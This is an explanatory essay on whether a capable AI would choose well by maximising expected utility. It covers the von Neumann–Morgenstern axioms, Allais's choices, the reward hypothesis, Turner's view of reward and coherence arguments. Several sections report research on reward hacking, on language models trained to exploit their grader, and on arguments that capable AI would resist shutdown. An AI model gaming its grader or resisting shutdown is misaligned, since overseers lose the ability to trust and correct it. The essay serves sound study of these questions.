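# Would a capable AI choose best by weighing outcomes? What optimal decision-making by an algorithm presupposes

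## How a program decides by weighing outcomes

Expected utility maximisation is a method for choosing among options whose outcomes are uncertain. An *outcome* is a way things could turn out, described in as much detail as the agent needs to rank it. The agent, which may be a person, a firm or a computer program, gives each possible outcome a number, with higher numbers for outcomes it prefers. This assignment of numbers is called a *utility function*. For each option, the agent multiplies each outcome's number by the outcome's probability and adds up the products. It then chooses the option with the highest sum.

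In *If We Succeed* (2022), Stuart Russell traces the idea to the seventeenth century, when the theologian Antoine Arnauld proposed that people should maximise the average value of the possible results, weighting each by its probability. In the eighteenth century the Swiss mathematician Daniel Bernoulli replaced money in this average with its worth to its owner, which he called utility. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* gives his example: a rich man may sensibly pay 9,000 ducats for an even chance of 20,000 ducats or nothing, but a pauper may not. In 1944 John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern added axioms, which are conditions on an agent's preferences. An agent that meets them counts as maximising expected utility.

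AI researchers adopted the idea in the 1940s and 1950s, when they needed a working definition of intelligence. The definition that prevailed counts a machine as intelligent to the extent that its actions can be expected to achieve its objectives. This led to what Russell calls the standard model, in which people define the objective and the machine does the rest. Route-finding in satellite navigation works this way, and so did Deep Blue, the chess program that beat Garry Kasparov in 1997. How far better computation leads to better decisions depends on what each part of the computation requires.

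### The four steps

A program that decides by weighing outcomes does the following.

1. It lists the options.
2. It predicts which outcomes each option could lead to, and how probable each outcome is.
3. It scores the outcomes with a utility function and averages the scores for each option, weighting them by probability.
4. It takes the option with the highest average.

The average is the option's *expected utility*. For an option *a*,

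$$EU(a) = \sum_{o} P(o \mid a)\,u(o)$$

where *o* runs over the possible outcomes, *P(o | a)* is the probability of outcome *o* given that the program takes option *a*, and *u(o)* is the utility of that outcome. Decision theorists call an option, when they describe it by its possible outcomes and their probabilities, a *lottery*, whether or not anyone is gambling. They disagree about how to read "given", but the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that the rival readings part only in some cases, most famously where the choice itself is evidence about facts already settled.

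Herbert Simon (1955), in *A Behavioral Model of Rational Choice*, examined what much the same procedure requires of the chooser. He distinguished the full set of alternatives from the smaller set that the chooser considers. A program can only choose from the alternatives it considers, which may not include the best plan. The chooser must also specify each outcome exactly, with no unanticipated consequences, and be able to judge whether any outcome is better than, worse than or as good as any other. Simon saw no evidence that people do, or could, perform these computations in choices of any complexity.

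He was writing about human beings. A machine with more speed and memory can consider more options and trace more consequences, so some of his doubts weaken as machines improve. But speed and memory do not by themselves supply a standard for scoring outcomes.

### Why a sort needs a key

Taking the highest score is by far the easiest step. Python, a widely used programming language, has a built-in function, max, that does it in one pass through the list. *Sorting Techniques*, a guide by Dalke and Hettinger in Python's documentation, explains that a programmer controls what such a function compares by supplying a *key*, a rule that turns each item into the value to be compared. The guide uses three student records: John has an A and is 15, Jane has a B and is 12, and Dave has a B and is 10. With age as the key, the order is Dave, Jane, John, but John comes first when the key is grade. The key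 can also use data from outside the records. Sorting the same three names by a separate table of new grades puts Jane first.

Some items cannot be ranked until the programmer decides what to do with them. For example, Python cannot rank a number against None. Ties are less of a problem, because Python's sort leaves tied items in their original order, and expected utility theory permits choosing any of the options tied for best.

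A program asked for the most efficient option still needs a key, because efficiency depends on what people value. Paul Heyne, an economist writing for the online economics library Econlib, argued that efficiency is not a purely physical measure. By the basic law of thermodynamics, physical output always equals physical input, so in strictly physical terms every process is perfectly efficient. An engineer who rates one machine above another is counting only the useful work, and calling work "useful" is already a valuation. Goodwin makes the same point about economic policy in *Is efficiency always the goal?*, arguing that people have to adopt a standard of value before they can apply the definition of efficiency.

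Economists usually use money as the standard, and Heyne defended this practice. It lets the owner of a corner lot choose between a florist and a petrol station by accepting the higher bid, without polling the town. He also acknowledged that it counts only the valuations of people willing and able to pay.

Medicine uses several standards of efficiency. According to *Efficiency in health care*, clinic managers may care more about productive efficiency, which means getting the most output from the available inputs, while national policy makers need allocative efficiency, which means distributing resources to serve goals such as population health. Even productive efficiency can be measured in more than one way. *Definition and understanding of “efficiency” in healthcare provision research* distinguishes technical efficiency, which compares the amounts of inputs and outputs, from cost efficiency,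 which puts a price on the inputs. An instruction to run a clinic's van efficiently is therefore incomplete until someone specifies what the van should produce and at what cost.

### One van and three rankings

Suppose the clinic has three plans for the van's day. Plan A makes 40 deliveries, 5 of them urgent. Plan B uses a road that sometimes jams, so it makes 60 deliveries with probability 0.6 and 15 with probability 0.4, none of them urgent. Plan C makes 30 deliveries, all urgent. The program can score the plans with any of three keys.

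| Plan | Expected deliveries | Expected square root of deliveries | Expected deliveries, urgent ones counted three times |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 40 | **6.32** | 50 |
| B | **42** | 6.20 | 42 |
| C | 30 | 5.48 | **90** |

B wins on expected deliveries, with 0.6 × 60 + 0.4 × 15 = 42. A wins if the score is the square root of the number of deliveries. Each further delivery then adds less to the score than the one before, much as an extra ducat means less to a rich man, so the extra parcels on B's good day no longer make up for its bad day. B's average score is 6.20, the same as for about 38.4 certain deliveries, which is a little short of A's 40. Counting urgent deliveries three times puts C far ahead.

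Every column uses the same plans, probabilities and algorithm, and only the key differs. A faster computer would find the same three winners sooner.

The clinic does not always need an exact weight for urgent deliveries. If an urgent delivery counts 1.4 times as much as an ordinary one, all three plans score 42. Plan B scores highest below that weight, and plan C scores highest above it. A manager who is sure that an urgent parcel matters at least twice as much as an ordinary one can therefore choose C without settling on an exact figure.

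The number of deliveries and its square root rank outcomes in the same order, with 60 above 40, 40 above 30, and 30 above 15. They differ only in *how much* better they rate one outcome than another, and averaging depends on that. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows the same effect with a walker who faces a 0.6 chance of rain. If getting wet scores 0, staying dry but carrying an umbrella 5, and staying dry with free hands 10, then taking the umbrella has the higher average score, 5 to 4. If the scores are instead 2, 4 and 8, the outcomes keep the same order, but leaving the umbrella at home has the higher average, 4.4 to 4.

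A program that looked only at worst cases would not have this sensitivity. Simon describes such a rule, max-min, which picks the option whose worst outcome is best. Applied to the number of deliveries, it selects A, whose worst outcome is 40, compared with 30 for C and 15 for B. Russell and Song point out in their course slides, *Rational Decisions*, that any rescaling that preserves the order leaves a worst-case decision unchanged, so the rule would also select A using the square root of deliveries. Whether to average or to guard against the worst is thus a further decision, which the delivery data do not determine.

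### What "the best choice" can mean

Asking whether the program would make the best choice combines three separate questions: whether it finds the option it ranks highest, whether its ranking is the right one, and whether finding that option counts as choosing.

Finding the top-ranked plan takes search and arithmetic. This is trivial with three plans but hard with thousands of parcels and possible routes, so more computing power helps most directly here. Whether the top-ranked plan is a good choice also depends on the utility function and the probabilities. *Making Simple Decisions*, a set of course slides from the University of Washington, states that an agent that maximises expected utility achieves the highest possible performance, averaged over the environments it might face, if its utility function correctly reflects the performance measure. As for the probabilities, B loses its lead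 in expected deliveries once the chance of a clear road falls below about 0.56. A program that wrongly put that chance at 0.6 would still find the top of its ranking correctly, but the ranking itself could be wrong.

Whether the ranking is right depends on what it is supposed to track. The *true objective* is what the designers or users want achieved. Here, that might be getting medicines in time to patients who cannot wait. This is hard to measure, so the designers set the system to maximise a *proxy*, a measurable stand-in such as the number of deliveries.

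Often they train the program instead of writing the four steps into it. Training scores the system's behaviour and uses that score, the *reward*, to strengthen some behaviours and weaken others. The result is a *policy*, a rule that determines what the agent does in each situation it may meet. For example, a policy might have the van drive to the nearest address unless the main road is blocked. The proxy has shaped what the van does whether the policy weighs outcomes as it runs or simply responds to the situation in the way that earned reward in training.

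A proxy is a *misspecified objective* when it ranks some outcomes differently from the true objective. Suppose the clinic has been running plan A and wants urgent deliveries counted three times, but installs a program that maximises total deliveries. The program switches the van to plan B, which raises the proxy score from 40 to 42 but lowers the true score from 50 to 42.

Skalse, Howe and Krasheninnikov (2022), in *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking*, gave the first formal definition of *reward hacking*, in which optimising an imperfect proxy leads to poor performance on the true reward. *Correlated Proxies* (Laidlaw and colleagues, 2024) defines "poor" as earning less true reward than a base policy, such as typical human driving. It also requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the situations and actions that the base policy produces. With plan A as the base policy,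 the clinic's new program meets this definition, provided that the delivery count and the true score used to rise and fall together under plan A. That correlation would explain why a sensible manager trusted the count. Goodhart's law, that a measure tends to stop tracking its goal once it becomes the target, covers such cases in general.

A more capable search does not fix a ranking of this kind. Russell says AI research has worked on systems that are better at making decisions, but these systems do not make better decisions if their objectives diverge from human ones. He thinks the standard model suits artificial settings such as a simulated Go board, where people can state the objective completely and correctly. In other settings, he would have machines treat the true objective as uncertain and learn about it from human behaviour.

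Even if the ranking is right and the program finds its top, it may be unclear whether the program has chosen anything or has only worked out a maximum that its designers fixed when they wrote the key. The theory leaves this open, partly because people use it in two ways. AI Impacts' *What do coherence arguments imply about the behavior of advanced AI?* (2021) describes maximising expected utility as a strategy that an agent carries out by assigning values and probabilities and always taking the action with the highest expected value. The encyclopedia article *Decision Theory* presents maximising as a way of assessing the results of decision procedures, so a rational agent need only act *as if* it were maximising.

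On that reading, a dispatcher who has never heard of expected utility can pass the test by sending the van on plan C, and so can a program that only computes expected utilities. The test compares the plans they select. It doesn't cover what else choosing requires, which is a question that arises in disputes about free will.

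## What it means to rank outcomes by a utility function

An *ordinal* utility function records only the order of preference among outcomes. If the clinic prefers 60 deliveries to 40, and 40 to 15, then the scores 3, 2 and 1 represent its preference, and so do 1,000, 2 and 1. A *cardinal* utility function also records how the gaps between outcomes compare in size, for instance that the step from 15 deliveries to 40 matters more to the clinic than the step from 40 to 60.

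Ranking the outcomes is enough to choose between options when each leads to one certain outcome. Under uncertainty, the sizes of the gaps between utilities matter too, which is why scoring the van by deliveries and by their square root led to different plans. Supporters of ordinal utility, which the economist Vilfredo Pareto introduced in 1906, doubted that such gaps meant anything, because they saw no way to observe that one preference is 1.7 times as strong as another. Von Neumann and Morgenstern answered that the gaps can be inferred from the gambles an agent will accept.

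### The theorem and its four axioms

Their theorem concerns an agent that compares lotteries. *L* ≿ *M* means that the agent likes lottery *L* at least as much as *M*, and *L* ~ *M* means that it is indifferent between them. *pL* + (1 − *p*)*M* is a gamble that yields *L* with probability *p* and *M* otherwise. The table lists the four axioms, with an example of a preference that violates each one.

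| Axiom | Condition | A preference that breaks it |
|---|---|---|
| Completeness | For any *L* and *M*, either *L* ≿ *M* or *M* ≿ *L*, or both | Having no view on two plans, which differs from liking them equally |
| Transitivity | If *L* ≿ *M* and *M* ≿ *N*, then *L* ≿ *N* | Preferring plan A to B, B to C, and C to A |
| Independence | *L* ≿ *M* exactly when *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ≿ *pM* + (1 − *p*)*N*, for any *N* and any *p* above 0 and below 1 | Preferring an apple to a banana, but a coin that pays a banana on heads to one that pays an apple, when both pay chocolate on tails |
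| Continuity | If *L* ≿ *M* ≿ *N*, some *p* makes *pL* + (1 − *p*)*N* ~ *M* | Refusing to trade a certain 40 deliveries for a gamble on 60, however small the chance of a fatal crash |

The fruit example comes from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), which also cites justice and mercy as values that a person may be unable to compare. A person can find options incommensurable in this way without being confused. But an agent with cyclic preferences is vulnerable to a money pump, a series of trades that it accepts one by one and that leaves it worse off.

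The continuity axiom rules out absolute priorities, where no gain of one kind could ever make up for the slightest risk of a loss of another kind. This looks harsh when one of the outcomes is a death, but a clinic that sends out a van already accepts some small chance of a fatal crash in exchange for deliveries.

The theorem states that an agent's preferences satisfy all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function *u* such that

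$$L \succsim M \quad\text{exactly when}\quad \sum_o P_L(o)\,u(o) \;\ge\; \sum_o P_M(o)\,u(o),$$

where *P_L(o)* is the probability of outcome *o* under lottery *L*. Any two functions that do this for the same agent differ only in their zero point and their unit.

### Building the scale

The proof gives a procedure for finding the numbers, and the delivery van example is enough to show how it works. In the previous section, one agent scored a day by the square root of its deliveries. Suppose an observer sees only that agent's choices.

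1. The observer picks a good outcome and a bad one to anchor the scale and sets *u*(60) = 1 and *u*(15) = 0. Any two numbers would do, as long as the first is larger.
2. The observer offers the agent 40 deliveries for certain, or a gamble that yields 60 with probability *p* and 15 otherwise. At *p* = 0.5 the agent takes the certain 40. At *p* = 0.7 it takes the gamble.
3. The observer adjusts *p* until the agent is indifferent. That happens when *p*√60 + (1 − *p*)√15 = √40, which gives *p* ≈ 0.633. So *u*(40) = 0.633.
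4. The same procedure with 30 deliveries gives *u*(30) = 0.414.

Plan B is the gamble in step 2 with *p* fixed at 0.6. This agent prefers the gamble to a guaranteed 40 deliveries only if *p* is at least 0.633, so it chooses plan A. An agent that values every delivery equally needs a *p* of only about 0.556, so it chooses plan B.

On this scale, an outcome's utility is the probability of getting 60 deliveries rather than 15 that the agent would accept in exchange for that outcome. This is why averaging is the right way to combine utilities. Suppose a new plan gives 40 deliveries or 30, each with probability one half. Independence lets the observer replace each outcome with the gamble between 60 and 15 deliveries that the agent likes equally well. The plan's probability of 60 deliveries is then 0.5 × 0.633 + 0.5 × 0.414, or about 0.524, with 15 deliveries otherwise. The agent prefers plan B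 because its probability of 60 deliveries is higher, at 0.6.

Multiplying every utility by the same positive number, or adding the same number to each, changes none of these choices. For example, multiplying the utilities by 3.873 and then adding 3.873 recovers the square roots: 3.87 for 15 deliveries, 6.32 for 40 and 7.75 for 60. The two scales differ only in zero point and unit, like Celsius and Fahrenheit. Squaring the utilities keeps the outcomes in the same order but lowers *u*(40) to 0.40, so plan B now wins with an expected utility of 0.6.

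Because the zero point is arbitrary, calling one outcome "twice as good" as another is meaningless. Only comparisons between differences in utility stay the same when the scale changes. We also can't add the clinic manager's utilities to a patient's without first deciding how large one person's unit is relative to the other's, which the theorem provides no way to do.

The theorem also doesn't explain why an agent has its preferences. An observer uses the figure 0.633 to summarise choices such as turning down plan B, but the agent doesn't turn the plan down because 0.6 is less than 0.633. An agent that meets the axioms needn't calculate anything or have sensible aims. A manager who wanted as many lost parcels as possible could satisfy all four. The theorem takes the probabilities as given, although the statistician Leonard Savage later proved a theorem that derives them from preferences too.

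The theorem does not show that an agent *ought* to satisfy the axioms. Each axiom needs its own defence, and independence has been disputed the most.

### Allais's choices

In 1953 the French economist Maurice Allais published a pair of choices that many thoughtful people answer in a way that violates independence. In a common version, someone draws one of 100 numbered tickets, and the prizes, in millions of dollars, are as follows.

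| Option | Ticket 1 | Tickets 2–11 | Tickets 12–100 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 2 | 0 | 5 | 1 |
| 3 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| 4 | 0 | 5 | 0 |

Many people choose option 1, the certain million, over option 2, but many of the same people choose option 4 over option 3, because a 10% chance of five million looks far better to them than an 11% chance of one million.

No utility function fits both answers. Choosing option 1 over option 2 requires 0.11*u*(1) > 0.10*u*(5) + 0.01*u*(0), after the shared 0.89*u*(1) cancels out. Choosing option 4 over option 3 requires the reverse inequality. The two pairs differ only in what tickets 12 to 100 pay, and within each pair those tickets pay the same under either option, so by independence they should make no difference to the choice.

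One response is that the common answers are mistakes. Savage first gave them himself, then changed one after he laid the choices out by ticket. The philosopher Lara Buchak, in *Risk and Rationality* (2013), argues that the common answers can be rational. Expected utility theory lets an agent decide how much it values each outcome and how probable each is. Buchak also lets the agent decide how much the worse possibilities in a gamble should count against the better ones. A certain million carries no risk, which is a feature of the whole option and not of any single ticket.

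Her rule starts from the worst outcome and adds each possible improvement, weighted by a function *r* of the probability of getting at least that improvement. For a gamble with two outcomes,

$$REU = u(\text{worse}) + r(p)\,\bigl[u(\text{better}) - u(\text{worse})\bigr],$$

where *p* is the probability of the better outcome. Setting *r(p)* = *p* gives back expected utility. A cautious agent might have *r(p)* = *p*². If it values nothing at 0, one million at 1 and five million at 2, it scores option 1 at 1 and option 2 at 0.990, then option 3 at 0.012 and option 4 at 0.020. These are the answers people commonly give.

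The same rule offers a second explanation of why an agent might reject plan B. Suppose the clinic values every delivery equally but weighs risk by *p*². Plan B then scores 15 + 0.36 × 45 = 31.2, well below plan A's 40. An observer using the recipe above would find that the clinic becomes indifferent at *p* ≈ 0.745, and would wrongly conclude that it values each further delivery less than the last. An observer who sees only choices between A and B cannot tell whether the clinic's caution comes from its utilities or its attitude to risk. Buchak's agent is still less cautious than one that follows the max-min rule.

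Defenders of the orthodox theory reply that only one ticket comes up. If it is ticket 7, the prizes on tickets 12 to 100 are things that did not happen, so they should not affect how good the result is. Defenders also object that the agent's preference depends on how it groups its decisions. If the clinic runs plan B for 250 days and jams occur independently, the good and bad days largely cancel out, and the *p*² agent scores the whole year at about 41.2 deliveries a day. It therefore prefers plan B when it evaluates the year as a whole, but plan A when it evaluates each morning separately. Someone who shares Buchak's view can reply that the agent should then choose a plan for the year, but that makes the right choice depend on how far ahead the agent looks.

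Another orthodox reply accepts the common answers but redescribes the outcomes. Getting nothing after turning down a certain million feels worse than getting nothing after taking a long shot. If "nothing, with regret" and "nothing" are different outcomes, they can have different utilities, and the contradiction disappears. This seems right for people who would feel the regret. Buchak objects that many people don't expect to feel regret and simply care about how the gamble's possible outcomes are distributed. The reply also poses a risk to the theory, because if theorists may redescribe outcomes whenever a preference doesn't fit, they can make any preference fit.

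### Three ways to have a utility function

The claim that an AI system has a utility function can rest on very different facts about the system. The system may compute one, as the clinic's program does, in which case a programmer could find the lines of code that hold the numbers and change them.

Designers may instead have trained the system on a reward, such as the number of deliveries. The finished policy might contain no count of deliveries, just as a driver who learned under a bonus scheme may keep the same habits after the scheme ends.

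The system's choices may also merely fit a utility function, as the dispatcher's did. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem establishes only this kind of fit. Concluding from it that the system calculates how to raise some quantity requires a further argument.

### Why some utility function fits any behaviour

Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, argued that saying a system maximises *some* expected utility does not restrict its behaviour at all. He was responding to a familiar argument for worrying about advanced AI, which holds that a very capable system will avoid exploitable mistakes, that a system without such mistakes maximises expected utility, and that systems that maximise expected utility pursue goals, often dangerously.

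His construction treats complete histories as outcomes, where a history is everything the system observes and does, in order. It assigns utility 1 to every history in which each action is the one the system would take at that point, and 0 to all others. The system is then certain to score 1, the maximum. The construction works for a robot that twitches for ever, and for one whose motors follow a stream of random numbers, because whatever twitches they produce can be assigned utility 1. Neither robot is trying to achieve anything in the ordinary sense. *Comment on Coherence arguments do not imply goal directed behavior*, a forum reply, gives the argument two premises, that any behaviour maximises some utility function and that not all behaviour is goal-directed. So maximising a utility function cannot show that a system has goals.

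The same reply calls the argument technically sound but incomplete. Most of the argument's opponents agree that the construction works, but object that nobody cares about utility functions of that kind. The construction depends on letting the outcome include the system's own actions. Suppose a delivery van's software could have delivered 60 parcels by evening and had correctly predicted this, but kept the van circling the depot all afternoon with 20 still aboard. If the outcome is only the number of parcels delivered, the software is not maximising any utility function that rises with deliveries. If the outcome also includes the route, circling the depot may be what maximises its utility function.

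Training is another reason to set the strange functions aside. Developers usually grade systems on results such as a solved problem or a working program, and a system that wasted effort on circular behaviour would score badly. Living things face similar pressure, because food and energy run out. In *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, Grace (2021) makes a different argument against Shah, that coherence arguments do imply some pressure towards goals.

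Shah accepts that people will probably build systems with goals, but he argues that this conclusion needs a premise about what the system cares about, or about how people build and train it, and that mathematics alone does not provide one. That seems correct, and it also shows that a useful claim about an AI's utility function would have to fix the list of outcomes before anyone looks at the behaviour, so that the behaviour can fail to fit. Allais's choices, likewise, pose a problem for expected utility only if the outcomes are fixed as sums of money, with no finer distinctions between them.

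### The reward hypothesis

In reinforcement learning, designers usually give the system a number, called a reward, at every step and train it to make the total large. The computer scientist Richard Sutton proposed the *reward hypothesis*, which holds that whatever people mean by a goal can be thought of as maximising the expected sum of these rewards. If the hypothesis is true, a designer who cannot express a task as a reward has not yet found the right reward.

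Bowling and colleagues ask exactly which goals the hypothesis covers. They treat a goal as a preference over lotteries whose outcomes are histories of observations and actions. If the preference satisfies von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms, a suitable reward always exists, because the designer can reward each step by the amount it changes the utility of the whole history so far. But computing that reward may require remembering the entire history, whereas reinforcement learning normally uses a *Markov* reward, which depends only on the latest step.

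For a Markov reward to exist, the preference has to satisfy a fifth axiom, which Bowling and colleagues call temporal γ-indifference. Together the five axioms are equivalent to there being a utility function with the form

$$u(t \cdot h) = r(t) + \gamma(t)\,u(h).$$

Here *t* is a first step, *h* is the history that follows, *r(t)* is the reward for that step, and *γ(t)*, a number between 0 and 1, is the discount the step applies to everything after it. Putting the same step before two possible futures can therefore shrink the difference in utility between them or leave it unchanged, but never reverse it.

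Some ordinary goals require a preference that reverses depending on what has already happened. Suppose a manager wants the van to use each of two roads once, to spread the traffic. Whichever road it takes first, she prefers the other for the second trip. A discount between 0 and 1 can't reverse her preference, so no reward that depends only on the current trip can express what she wants.

Abel, Dabney and colleagues had already found such cases in *On the Expressivity of Markov Reward* (2021), starting from the behaviour a designer wants. The designer either names the policies she would accept, or ranks policies or sequences of moves. For each of these ways of stating a task, they proved that there are environments and tasks for which no Markov reward works. In one example, an agent on a grid should always move in the same direction, whichever direction it picks. *On the Limitations of Markovian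 Rewards* (2024) explains why no Markov reward captures this task. If always going north and always going east are both optimal, then north and east are both optimal moves in every square, so a zigzag is also optimal. Similarly, no Markov reward makes playing rock, paper and scissors with equal probability the only optimal policy. If the even mixture is optimal, so is each of the three moves, and a player who always throws rock does equally well.

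Abel and colleagues wrote an algorithm that takes an environment and a set of acceptable policies and either returns a suitable reward or reports that none exists. To see how often none exists, they ran it on small environments, typically with four states and three actions, drawing 200 random sets of policies for each setting. In nearly every setting, some of the sets had no suitable reward, and the share without one grew as the acceptable policies became less alike. Random sets of policies are a poor sample of the tasks people care about, so these shares are little evidence of how often this happens in practice, but they do show that the failures aren't confined to a few contrived puzzles. A further theorem, which may matter more to designers, is that a task can have a suitable reward in each of several environments without any single reward working in all of them.

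Many of the failures disappear if the designer includes more information in the current state. If the state includes the road that the van took last time, a reward for "this trip used the other road" depends only on the latest step. Abel and several co-authors showed in later work that adding to the state in this way resolves their two-action version of the problem. The same change can work for a goal that penalises variance. In an example from Bowling and colleagues, an agent receives 0 or 1 by chance and then chooses to receive 0 or 1. If its goal penalises variance enough, it should choose the opposite of what chance gave it, which it can do only if its state includes the first result.

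A hard limit on an average is harder to fit into a utility function. Suppose the clinic wants to make as many deliveries as possible while keeping its expected fuel use within budget. It can run a 40-parcel route that exactly meets the budget, run a 60-parcel route that goes 10 litres over, or leave the van in the garage and save 10 litres. The limit rules out the 60-parcel route, so the clinic prefers the 40-parcel one. Now suppose a coin flip decides whether the van runs its route or stays in the garage. With the 40-parcel route, the clinic averages 20 deliveries. With the 60-parcel route, it averages 30 and stays within budget, so it now prefers the 60-parcel route, which violates independence. Bowling and colleagues use a similar case to show that such goals fall outside the hypothesis, and they give a second case that violates continuity.

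The reward hypothesis also assumes completeness, so accepting it rules out goals whose parts are incommensurable, as *Three Dogmas of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) points out. The hypothesis is true of exactly the goals that meet the five axioms, and a designer can check whether a given goal meets them before training starts. Whether training on a suitable reward produces a system that shares the goal is a separate question.

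### What a trained system pursues

Alex Turner, an AI alignment researcher, argued in 2022 that in the algorithms he had in mind, reward is only a factor in updating the system's parameters. After a rewarded action, the update makes the computations that led to it more likely to run again in similar situations. He argued that people misread this role when they speak as if the trained system wants reward, the way a chess program tries to reach high-scoring positions.

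Turner illustrates this with a robot that collects litter. Each time the robot puts litter in a bin, a person presses a button that delivers reward. The update strengthens the computations active at that moment, which are about recognising litter, reaching for it and finding the bin. The robot may later work out that the button controls its training, but it will judge any plan to press the button by the aims it already has. If it trained itself to press buttons, it would collect less litter, so by Turner's account it has a reason to leave the button alone.

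Turner argues that selecting systems for getting reward need not produce systems that seek reward, because training selects just as strongly for whatever goes together with reward. If the only red object in the training environment is the goal, then selecting for reward also selects for reaching red things. Evolution selected humans for leaving descendants, but it did not produce people who care chiefly about that. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer et al., 2026) describes a real case from machine learning in which researchers rewarded an agent for collecting a coin that always lay at the right-hand end of the level, and the agent learned to run to the right.

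This argument combines two claims. The first, a conceptual claim, is that a reward function is part of a training procedure, and that calling it the system's utility function confuses the cause of a policy with the policy's aims. The coin example is enough to establish this. The second is a prediction that trained systems mostly will not pursue reward, and whether it holds depends on the details of the system. Turner restricted his essay to methods that adjust a policy directly without a model of the world. A commenter in the LessWrong thread *When is reward ever the optimization target* objects that capable agents, including people, do use such models for important decisions, predicting the result of each action and choosing the one that achieves a goal. If designers build a planner that ranks its options by predicted reward, then reward is its goal by construction, and it has a utility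 function in the sense that it computes one.

Turner has since acknowledged that language models raise a further difficulty. They are trained on a vast amount of text before reinforcement learning begins, so they can already represent the idea that a grader is scoring them. An update can then strengthen reasoning about the grader as well as about the task.

We can't tell which thoughts grew stronger by observing a model's ordinary behaviour. Apollo Research's *Measuring Reward-Seeking via Contrastive Belief Updates* (2026) explains that a model that pursues the grader's approval and a model that pursues the intended goal act alike whenever the grader rewards the intended behaviour. Apollo, an organisation that evaluates AI systems, worked with OpenAI on a way to tell them apart. Højmark and colleagues trained copies of a model on invented documents, some saying that the grader rewards completing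 the task and others that it rewards honesty. If the model pursues only the intended goal, the documents should have little effect on its behaviour.

The model's beliefs made a considerable difference, and more so later in training. In an earlier version of the model, the measured behaviour appeared in 40% of cases under one belief and 24% under the other, and the gap was much larger in the later version. The researchers also tested an open model, gpt-oss-120b, before and after training it to exploit its grader. The average shift towards whatever the grader supposedly preferred rose from 33% to 86%. These results count against the prediction that trained systems will rarely pursue reward, at least for language models after heavy reinforcement learning. They don't refute the conceptual claim, since the researchers could not tell from the reward function what the models were pursuing and had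 to run an experiment to find out.

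## Whether a capable agent must have a utility function

Some researchers argue that a sufficiently capable agent will act as if it maximised expected utility, however it was built, because any other agent wastes things it values. They therefore think we can infer something about a system's preferences from its capability alone, before testing it.

This is called the *coherence argument*, and it relies on the idea of a dominated strategy. A strategy is *dominated* if another would leave the agent better off in some respect the agent cares about and worse off in none.

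1. If no utility function fits an agent's choices, the agent is liable to follow dominated strategies.
2. Sufficiently capable agents do not follow dominated strategies.
3. So some utility function fits the choices of every sufficiently capable agent.

Bales (2023), in *Will AI Avoid Exploitation?*, credits the AI researcher Steve Omohundro with first sketching the argument and Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of advanced AI, with developing it. People who use the argument often then infer that capable systems would gather resources and resist being shut down. Bales points out that the conclusion is useful only if it helps people predict what such systems will do. Someone has to fix the list of outcomes in advance to make such predictions, as Shah's construction showed. The examples below use outcomes such as pizzas, lives and sums of money.

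### How inconsistent choices waste things

Arbital's *Coherence theorems* repeats Omohundro's example of a person who prefers San Francisco to San Jose, Oakland to San Francisco, and San Jose to Oakland. Because these preferences are circular, the person will spend a lot of money on taxis from one city to the next.

In *Coherent decisions imply consistent utilities*, Yudkowsky (2017) turns the same pattern into a money pump. A diner who is about to receive a slice of mushroom pizza prefers onion to pineapple, pineapple to mushroom, and mushroom to onion.

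1. The diner pays a penny to swap the mushroom slice for pineapple.
2. Someone offers onion in place of the pineapple, free of charge, and the diner accepts.
3. Someone offers mushroom in place of the onion, again free, and the diner accepts.

The diner now has the original mushroom slice and one penny less. Keeping that slice and the penny would have been better no matter how good each topping is, and any consistent ranking of the three toppings would have prevented the loss.

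In Yudkowsky's example, a hospital administrator has a fixed budget and cares only about how many lives it saves. A dialysis machine costs $100,000 and saves three lives, while a liver transplant costs $1,000,000 and saves one. If he pays for the transplant and turns down ten such machines, he gives up thirty lives to save one. To avoid such waste, he has to act as if a life had a single price, accepting options that cost less per life and refusing those that cost more. He needn't have a price in mind. If he accepts everything below $500,000 a life and refuses everything above $600,000, any price in between fits his choices. A single price may not fit the best choices when some options cost more than the remaining budget.

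The same reasoning applies when outcomes aren't all measured in one unit, such as lives. In Yudkowsky's example, Alice starts with 8 apples and 1 orange. She trades 8 apples for 2 oranges, then an orange for 2 apples, then another orange for 3 apples, and ends up with 5 apples and 1 orange, 3 apples fewer than she started with. Her first trade makes sense only if an orange is worth at least 4 apples to her, and her second only if it is worth at most 2.

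Yudkowsky also constructs a money pump for people who make the common choices in Allais's problem. Setting A of a switch pays $1 million for certain, and setting B pays $5 million with probability 0.9. The switch starts at A, and in a minute a coin toss will decide whether the player gets what the switch is set to or nothing. Before the toss, A gives a 50% chance of $1 million and B a 45% chance of $5 million, so the player pays a penny to switch to B. If the player wins the toss, the choice is between a certain $1 million and a 90% chance of $5 million, so the player pays another penny to switch back to A.

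This pump doesn't work on a player who looks ahead. A player who expects to move the switch back can decline to pay the first penny. The player can also pay once and then leave the switch at B, as planned. Sticking to a plan like this is called *resolute choice*, and it means turning down a swap that the player would now like to make. So whether inconsistent preferences lead to a loss can depend on how the agent plans, and this matters even more when preferences are incomplete.

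### What the theorems prove

Yudkowsky says in a note that his demonstrations are not proofs, and he refers readers to theorems in the mathematical literature. In 2023 the philosopher Elliott Thornley examined the theorems people usually cite and argued that none of them states the first premise.

| Theorem | What it establishes | What is missing |
|---|---|---|
| Von Neumann and Morgenstern's | A utility function fits an agent's preferences exactly when they meet the four axioms | Any mention of dominated strategies |
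| Savage's | A similar result that derives the probabilities from the preferences | Any mention of dominated strategies |
| Dutch book theorems | An agent whose degrees of belief break the rules of probability will accept bets that guarantee a loss | Any condition on preferences |
| Cox's | Degrees of belief that meet certain conditions behave like probabilities | Any condition on preferences |
| Wald's complete class theorem | No other policy dominates an agent's policy exactly when the policy maximises expected utility for some probabilities that rule nothing out | A reason to have complete and transitive preferences, which the theorem assumes |

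A Dutch book is a set of bets that loses money whatever happens. In Yudkowsky's example, an agent gives heads a probability of 60% and tails 70%. It values a promise of 0.8 apples on heads and 0.8 on tails at 0.6 × 0.8 + 0.7 × 0.8 = 1.04 apples, so it will trade a whole apple for a guaranteed 0.8. Avoiding such losses is a good reason to have consistent probabilities, but it doesn't determine how the agent should rank apples against anything else.

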